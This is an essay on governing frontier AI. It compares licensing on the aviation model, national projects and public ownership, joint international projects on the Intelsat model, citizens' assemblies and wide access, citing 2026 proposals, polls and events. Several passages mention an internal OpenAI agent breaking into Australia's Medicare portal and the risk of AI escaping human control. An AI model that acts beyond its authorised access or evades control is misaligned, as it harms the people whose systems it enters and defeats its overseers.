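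In a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, writes, "Companies produce, while governments have the duty of care." She thinks that a company that cannot control its agents may be negligent, but that a government that fails to act commits the worse offence, because citizens elected it to keep them safe. Company heads don't openly dispute this. Altman has said that citizens and their elected representatives "must make the rules", according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*.

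A government can also bind companies that would never adopt safeguards voluntarily. If the law requires every company to adopt a costly safeguard, careful companies no longer lose customers to careless ones in the same jurisdiction. Companies could try to agree on the safeguard among themselves, but Ramos warns that American antitrust law may prevent this and that people may suspect the companies of serving their own interests. A government order avoids the antitrust problem and much of the suspicion.

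People who accept these arguments still disagree about how much governments should take over. Some want governments to license private developers, some want a national project or public ownership, and others want several states to share control.

### Licensing on the aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the United States should regulate frontier models much as it regulates airliners, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI by making tests compulsory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of computing power to a qualified third party, which would test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research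 that could make the other three worse.

If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, since an official who could block any model for any reason could punish a company for its politics.

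According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. They would also have to report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Australia after its security team had the Medicare breach on record, so a deadline like this would have helped. However, the report would have gone to an American agency, which would then have had to tell the Australians.

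Regulators would rather choose which models to regulate by what the models can do than by how much computing power went into them. But they often learn what a model can do only after training, when somebody may already have stolen or misused it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) therefore defends computing power as a rough proxy for capability that everyone knows in advance. The usual threshold when Belfield wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only a few companies could reach.

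Belfield would also move the examination earlier. At first a developer would only notify the government before a large training run. Later it would submit a structured argument that the run was safe, and eventually the run would need approval, as rocket launches do. A company that refused could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. To catch secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be doing undeclared work. The plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, conspicuous data centres. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

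Amodei's June scheme applied its blocking power mainly at release, which leaves a gap, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for more. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
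2. A government agency or an authorised third party tests models, with power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access.
4. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days prevents a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless the safeguards are equally strong.

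Anthropic has adopted a trial version of the fourth principle, under which it waits 14 days before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, which suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Even the longer period may be too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

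He also came to support a larger role for American states. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had allowed a federal law to override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. Quotations in Mowshowitz's review show that by November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from being sued.

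### Who would write the licence

A licensing agency would depend heavily on a few very rich companies for its information, and probably for its staff. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the organisation LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In remarks reprinted by Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation, but said it could easily prove him wrong by backing a bill that contained the essay's proposals. Amodei says that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be among his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to bills in Congress could show fairly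 soon whether Bullock is right.

Other problems may matter more than outright lobbying. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and has a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more fundamentally that nobody yet knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will be. If they are right, certification by even an honest and independent examiner would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

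A captured regulator could be worse than none, because the companies would still be judging themselves and the public would be less likely to worry about it. Supporters of the aviation model can reply that the solution is to create a better regulator. Ramos wants an independent public institution with its own experts, and notes that Trump's executive order calls on developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Even 30 days is a short time for an agency that hasn't yet hired the people who would examine the model.

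### A national project or public ownership

Amodei admits that the comparison with aircraft may not last, and that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected this in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build AGI. The Pentagon might contract with AI companies as it does with Boeing, the companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and Congress would fund the work, but he did not expect researchers to become soldiers. By December 2026 the leading companies were still private, though the period he named had not yet begun.

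Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, but he also argued that the project would be right. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be at first the most powerful weapon in existence, and argued that democracies do not let chief executives command such weapons. He wrote that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also doubted that licensing could cope once AI began improving itself rapidly, because the decisions would resemble those of a war. Someone would have to choose, on ambiguous data, whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up.

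His argument from experience is strong, but it depends on the old restraints remaining effective when AI does more of the work of soldiers and officials. One restraint he names is a general who can refuse an illegal order. He also acknowledged that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

Security is a separate reason for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. It also cites a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. A state that took over AI in order to race would bring the race under public control without slowing it. To succeed, a national project would probably also need to absorb friendly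 developers and block unauthorised ones, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

Other proposals focus on ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and the data centres would run like public water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. The plan is cheaper than buying healthy companies, but it gives the public no control if the companies succeed, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

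Senator Bernie Sanders's planned American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the leading AI companies through a one-time tax. The government would hold voting shares and equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. OpenAI has suggested that the government receive 5 per cent instead, in a fund that would pay dividends to the public. Both ideas would share the profits of AI, but a 5 per cent stake would not let the government block a board's decisions.

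Government ownership creates a problem that licensing avoids. Senator Angus King asked whether the government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned, and called this a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum that holds it to account start to merge. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, disliked the idea of combining big government with big technology companies, which he regards as close to the two worst actors in America. Adam Thierer argues more generally against political control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for it.

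### The trouble with a single government

In September 2026, after Amodei told CBS correspondent Jo Ling Kent that it was strange for a private company to be building AI, she asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. "To the right combination of governments," he replied, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He feared that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He said he didn't know about handing it over, but he was open to some form of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments.

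A single government may be more dangerous than a single company, since it already has police, prisons and an army. This worry has already arisen in practice, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Elections and courts are the usual safeguards, but AI could help a leader get around them.

Joint control is supposed to make each government a check on the others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives two reasons why it would. First, each country would fear that the others might disempower it, so it would insist on safeguards. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a majority of a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. If, for illustration, each of nine leaders independently had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that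 five or more did would be below 0.1 per cent. The real chance would be higher because political moods spread between countries, and the argument helps only if the nine really have to agree.

### The plan to internationalise the atom

The United States considered giving up control of a comparably dangerous technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The consultants concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts. Uranium used in a power station can also be used in a bomb, and an inspector cannot see which a government intends. They proposed an international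 Atomic Development Authority that would control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its weapons.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present a version of it to the United Nations in June, wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no country able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, would have had to admit inspectors and lose the protection of its veto before the Americans gave up their weapons. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and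 destroy atomic weapons first and arrange the controls afterwards, which would have required the United States to give up its advantage first.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure had more than enough causes apart from the veto. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had lost hope in international control. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which followed in 1957, was much weaker because it could check how states used nuclear material but did not control the world's supply.

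Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one case, and their comparison suggests that international control would be easier for AI in some ways and harder in others. Today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and their economic systems are less incompatible. But private companies lead the development of AI, and outsiders find it harder to verify. There is also no obvious point at which more AI stops being militarily useful, whereas a country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more warheads. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* adds that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

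### What a joint AI project would look like

Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would take this approach, as the IAEA does. Countries and companies would keep their models, and the agency would promote access to AI and monitor whether national regulators met common standards. A separate agreement would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips. This may be easier to enforce than the nuclear equivalent because one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, while each sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would then start a joint project between the United States and its allies, beginning with a pilot, and seek agreements with adversaries last.

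CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model for such a project. Its member states pay for machines that few could afford alone, and each has one vote on its council. But CERN publishes its results, and a laboratory that published the parameters of a dangerous AI model would defeat its own purpose. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that AGI will probably have mostly commercial uses, rather than scientific or military ones. Forethought prefers Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly built and owned the first global satellite communications network.

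Its "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to train the project's models. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

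Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or whether to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a major decision. Without the second condition, the United States could make even major decisions alone if companies, which may buy shares but cannot vote, bought the whole 23 per cent. It would then hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds.

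No single country would hold a complete model. If it proves technically possible, the project would encrypt the parameters and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but every founding government would have access to switches that could shut them down. These safeguards address the distrust that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, since the smaller members would not have to rely on an American promise. They do less to address the concentration of knowledge, because many of the people who know how to train another model after a shutdown would still live in California.

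Forethought acknowledges that the proposal is unfair. A user in Sydney would have a founding government with a real say over major decisions, while a user in Nairobi would depend on a small part of the 10 per cent. Forethought considers the project less legitimate than a UN project but more feasible. The project would also train models perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone otherwise would, accepting faster progress in exchange for the ability to stop.

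### How long the public would have to wait

CBS's broadcast of Amodei's answer left out his remark that joint governance "would be the work of years", which appears in the fuller transcript in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Amodei has also written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. Lovely concludes from the two statements that public control, as Amodei imagines it, would arrive after the technology it was meant to govern. He suggests that nobody would accept an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say. He also wants the public to decide whether to build such a technology at all, perhaps through a citizens' assembly.

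Amodei could answer that he wants Congress to pass licensing now and that joint governance can follow. That fairly answers the charge of doing nothing, but a licensed Anthropic would still choose what to build and profit from it, and Kent had asked about giving up that control and profit. Part of the delay may be avoidable. The original Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent ones took effect only in 1973. Forethought's draft treaty copies this approach, leaving the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

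Legislatures are slow even without foreign partners. In June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He defended his earlier preference for rules requiring only transparency by arguing that detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have aimed at the wrong risks. But the same reasoning can justify waiting at every stage until it is too late. Congress could avoid some of the delay by setting the goals in law and letting an agency revise the thresholds, though unelected officials would then make more of the decisions.

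Governments can move fast when they are frightened. Aschenbrenner recalls that in March 2020 the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars within weeks, though he calls the response late and crude. Fear of AI had not had that effect on Washington by September 2026. When Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the two governments with the power to compel one rejected the proposal. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

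## The case that the public must consent before anyone builds

The company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 had not asked the public whether anyone should build superhuman AI, and neither had the governments that turned them down. Some critics think this decision had to come first and nobody had the right to skip it. In November, Amodei protested that he had always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Garrison Lovely answered in Obsolete that any such process would have to start with the question of whether to build the technology at all. A licence doesn't meet this objection, because it covers only who may build and how carefully.

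Lovely takes Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" and asks whether the American public, or any other, would vote to build it. He also asks whether any public would let AI systems keep improving themselves if the question went to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. He plainly expects the answer to be no in each case, but the objection does not depend on that, because failing to ask people can wrong them even if they would have agreed.

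Altman has said that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for AI's benefits and the agency it gives people. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that trade. Customers can consent only for themselves, even if, as defenders of the companies could argue, using AI products is a form of consent, like using cars and phones. A farmer who has never opened a chatbot would die in a global disaster along with the heaviest user. Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor in Johannesburg, wants to put the matter to a vote, though he admits in Daily Maverick that he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

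Public consent has to mean a collective decision that binds the losing side, because if everyone had to agree, one person among eight billion could block development. Somebody must then choose the voters, the question and the size of the majority, which gives them a good deal of influence over the answer.

### What opinion polls can settle

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to an answer so far. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll released in October by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

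That is a complaint about speed, and people who make it may still want the technology. Three other polls asked people what should happen next: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and a Politico survey described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample and dates below come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Al-Ahed News is a partisan outlet, but its other figures match Quinnipiac's own.

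| Poll, September 2026 | US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | Which of four options on pace comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
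| CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Should development slow down or stop? | Most wanted it slowed, very few wanted it stopped |

Support for a halt ranges from very few people to almost half, probably largely because the polls offered different choices. Quinnipiac and CBS included an option for slower development, while Politico offered only pausing or continuing. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63 per cent supported pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. Most CBS respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China does, which is close to Amodei's position and makes Lovely's forecast of a public refusal look less certain.

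The polls are more informative about public acceptance of the companies, which is low. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Politicians do little better. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI well, 39 per cent trusted neither. These questions don't directly measure whether people think a company has the right to build AI, since someone may distrust a company and still think it has that right.

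Answering a poll is neither giving nor withholding consent. To consent, people need a particular proposal to agree to, some idea of what it involves, and the power to stop it by saying no. A respondent who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast has seen no proposal and cannot stop one by answering. A poll can at most help predict how a real decision would go in the country it covers, and all of these polls covered only the United States. A vote of the whole world might go differently from an American one, so the outcome could depend heavily on which vote counts.

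### A prohibition by treaty

If nobody has consented to building powerful AI, an obvious remedy is to stop. Andrea Miotti, head of the nonprofit ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence because of its danger. Developers grow AI systems out of data and do not know how they work inside, and he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control of a system much more capable than they are. Even if a scientist found one, another company or country could rush ahead without it.

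Countries that joined the treaty would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build one. Miotti thinks they could detect such attempts early. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and the data centres that use them draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite pictures to track the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Like Belfield, Miotti concedes that these projects may not always be so easy to detect, so he wants the ban soon.

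Lack of consent strengthens his case. If building superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of death, the people who want to build it should get agreement first, and the rest of the world should not have to prove that the risk is large. But Miotti's argument and Lovely's would lead to different conclusions if a well-informed majority voted to go ahead. Lovely's objection would no longer apply, while someone who believes that nobody can control the system would still want it banned, much as an engineer would close an unsafe bridge that the town had voted to keep open.

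The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, partly merges the two ideas. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems outright, pause other advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a pause that, unlike a permanent ban, would leave the decision to the public. He would stop the training of new frontier models at once, seek a deal with China, and use the time for a broad public debate about what to do next.

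On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court can impose consequences that the Australian parliamentary committee could not. But a judge would rule on whether the companies had broken state law, so the plaintiffs could win without the public having decided anything.

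### An assembly chosen by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly whose decision nobody would know in advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei's September essay, they call for the assembly to represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

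Organisers choose the members of such an assembly by lot, a method called sortition. Tang describes an example from Taiwan in 2024, when scammers were using AI to make fraudulent advertisements. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do. They chose 447 of the people who replied, so that the group matched the population statistically, and seated them at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its proposer could convince the other nine people at the table.

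The method is attractive because AI affects everyone but, as DemocracyNext's *AI governance* notes, not everyone can take part in every decision. Members also have no campaign donors and don't face re-election, so a company has less to offer them. But the sample is never perfectly random. People who answer a text about scam advertisements probably care more about scams than people who ignore it, and matching members on characteristics such as age or region would not correct for that.

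Landemore and Tang insist that the assembly be independent because people in both Beijing and Washington would have to believe it. They think each side would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if it could trust the other to slow down too. Evaluators engaged by a company and applying its own risk thresholds cannot give a rival that assurance. The assembly would also need evaluators of some kind, since 447 ordinary people can't inspect a data centre, and funding from somebody who did not expect a particular answer.

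An assembly should probably have a narrower mandate than AI as a whole. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, favours questions about values and acceptable risk. An assembly could set limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly in an emergency without exceeding them, and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. For example, it might have decided beforehand how soon a company must tell a government about a breach like the one at Medicare. Whether to build superhuman AI is only partly a question about values and acceptable risk. Members could decide how much danger they would accept for a cure for cancer, but they would have to rely on experts to estimate the danger, and the experts disagree.

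Proposals differ most on how to get the public's decision carried out. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes using the government's buying power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three. No law would require companies to comply, but few would want to lose the business. The scheme could give the public real influence over how models behave, but no say in whether anyone builds a more powerful one.

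A plan in Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, relies on moral authority. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems acting as facilitators.
3. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the draft.

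No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which states lose some reputation for ignoring. She concedes that signatories violate the declaration daily. Countries that refused to take part could also be left out of joint safety research and chip supply arrangements. Such pressure is a slow way to restrain an industry that expects to transform the world within a few years.

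The first stage also gives the companies a large role in the process, although the September essay would exclude them from it. Landemore wants this stage because nothing else could reach so many people so fast, and accepts that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy. A chatbot that summarises people's opinions may also distort them by making them sound more like the chatbot's own answers. The Economist compared 25 leading models with people surveyed in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

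A global assembly would shock the countries that now lead in AI. If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 180, China about 170 and the United States about 40. Kenya would have seven, which would give the user in Nairobi more say than any of the plans for government control. It is hard to imagine the US government accepting such a body's decision on whether American companies may train their next models. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, March 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, but it was to begin with climate change.

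Some democrats distrust citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* reviews a book in which Landemore proposes replacing elected politicians, and concludes that the scheme would save democracy by removing what makes it democratic. Landemore has acknowledged a related problem, that deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred participants, so most people are excluded. An assembly on AI would leave elections in place, but the billions of people not selected could still say, as they can of Anthropic, that nobody asked them. A referendum on the assembly's proposal would answer that complaint better than the assembly could alone.

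### When companies asked the public

Companies have already tried asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model's constitution from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles and compared it with its standard model, which followed principles written inside the company. The model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as give it legitimacy.

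The 2023 experiment left the decisions with Anthropic. A small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with contributions from the model and a handful of outside experts. In an interview the next month, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. Obsolete calls the 2023 exercise little more than "market research", since the company alone chose whether and how to use the results. That seems harsh, given that the results were used to train a model, but Anthropic did have the final say. Participants could suggest how Claude should behave, but had no opportunity to say that they would rather Anthropic did not build it.

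Other companies' exercises had the same limit. In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported. Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller forums on generative AI. Companies can now question many people quickly and easily. In 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, mostly about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

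### When a government asked

Elected governments have gone further, though they also make the final decision. France convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose measures against climate change, and they produced 149. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, puts the share implemented at more than 60 per cent, or about 90 proposals. That figure comes from an advocate and may include measures that ministers weakened first. Even so, the convention appears to have had more effect on French policy than the 1,000 Americans had on Anthropic's later constitution, and anyone could compare its proposals with what the government did.

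Belgium has made citizens' assemblies permanent. Its German-speaking region has had a citizens' council since 2019, and Brussels regularly brings together 45 residents and 15 members of its parliament to work on subjects such as waste collection. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that the proposals are often not binding and that elected politicians decide whether to adopt them. Most of the supporters interviewed for the article liked this arrangement because they wanted to give people a stronger voice within the political system rather than replace it.

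Advice from a citizens' assembly may be enough for decisions about waste collection, but it cannot meet the demand for prior consent to building powerful AI, because a government that can overrule the assembly can build without the public's agreement. A binding vote by the assembly would meet the demand, but it would let a few hundred unelected people overrule a parliament that millions elected. Parliament could reduce this conflict by agreeing beforehand to hold a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed.

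### What a refusal would cost

Many technical people doubt that the public knows enough to decide. Assemblies partly answer this doubt, because members hear evidence before they vote. Frazier's council would get three months of briefings, but he would have experts in government and industry compile the training materials, so companies would help teach the people who choose the rules for those companies. Opposing sides could each call their own witnesses, as they do in court.

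Even good briefings can only convey what experts know at the time. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s. The assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a problem for the distant future, and governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. An assembly on AI that met before its members took the dangers seriously could give companies permission that a better-informed public would have refused. Regular votes would help, as long as nobody builds something irreversible between votes.

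Another reply repeats the displacement argument, that a refusal would bind only scrupulous developers. If Americans voted no and a Chinese laboratory went ahead anyway, their vote would not protect them from superintelligence, and they would have no vote in China. A public could reasonably refuse on the condition that other countries do too. The CBS respondents who wanted AI to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China may have meant something like this.

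Refusing to build powerful AI also affects people who were not asked. A reply to Miotti in Persuasion points out that the AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it, and that a ban might block both. Miotti would ban only superintelligence, so the objection applies to his proposal only if developing the vaccine requires a system that powerful. If it does, the patients the vaccine would have saved have as good a claim to be consulted as anyone else. Many of them may live in countries with few doctors, where people could reasonably accept more risk than Californians would.

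Building and waiting therefore both need justification. A government can lift a ban if the public changes its mind, although people will have died because of the delay. But it may be impossible to switch off a superintelligence that has escaped control, which favours a pause while the public decides. The decision should have a fixed date so that the pause does not become a permanent ban by default.

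## The case for spreading AI capability widely

A licensing agency, a joint project of nine governments and a citizens' assembly would each give one body the final decision about AI. Some people object to that whichever body decides. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, in the American libertarian magazine Reason, argues that nobody should trust any individual, company or government, including Altman, Amodei and the US Department of Defense, to protect their liberties indefinitely. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has complained about plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted in Unchained. People with this view want many holders of AI who can check one another, and they regard a large lead as dangerous in anyone's hands.

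Supporters of wide access could point to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Two days later Amazon's chief executive told the US government about a jailbreak. Romero (2026), in *Kayfable*, writes that officials pressed Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused, reportedly because it thought the danger was exaggerated. The government then used export controls to forbid Anthropic to serve the model to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. On 12 June Anthropic withdrew it from everyone to be sure of complying. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and Romero thinks it autocratic for a government to shut down a product after a rival's call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?*, expected the precedent to outlast the order. By November Anthropic was offering the public a successor,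 Fable 5.2, but for a while one government had decided whether people all over the world could use Fable 5.

### How several holders restrain one another

Customers who can switch providers do not have to accept one provider's decisions about prices, privacy or what its model will say. The threat of leaving also gives them some power over the provider, a small amount of what Pettit calls antipower. Competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives customers some of this power, but all three companies are American, so switching between them offers little protection from the US government. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can keep using it even if a company or government orders them to stop. Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, advises programmers to design systems without a "head that the state can point a gun at".

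Wider access also allows independent scrutiny. Researchers who have a model's parameters can test it, alter it and look inside it without asking permission, while those who use it through a company's service see only its answers and can lose their accounts. But the parameters don't show everything a model has done. The evidence about the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's logs, so publishing the agent's parameters would not have helped Australia find out where the agent had been.

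Being able to leave an AI provider and being able to scrutinize it both help to prevent coercion. If only one party has an AI that can break into everyone's computers, the others may have to do what that party asks. If several parties have one, a victim can defend itself or find an ally, and anyone tempted to bully must expect the others to join forces against them. This works only if the parties' systems are roughly comparable and the parties don't collude. Even millions of people with an older model may be unable to restrain a company that has a much newer one.

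| Form of access | Where a dissatisfied user can go | What outsiders can examine | Who can cut users off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider sells its best model to everyone | Nowhere comparable | The model's answers | The provider or its government |
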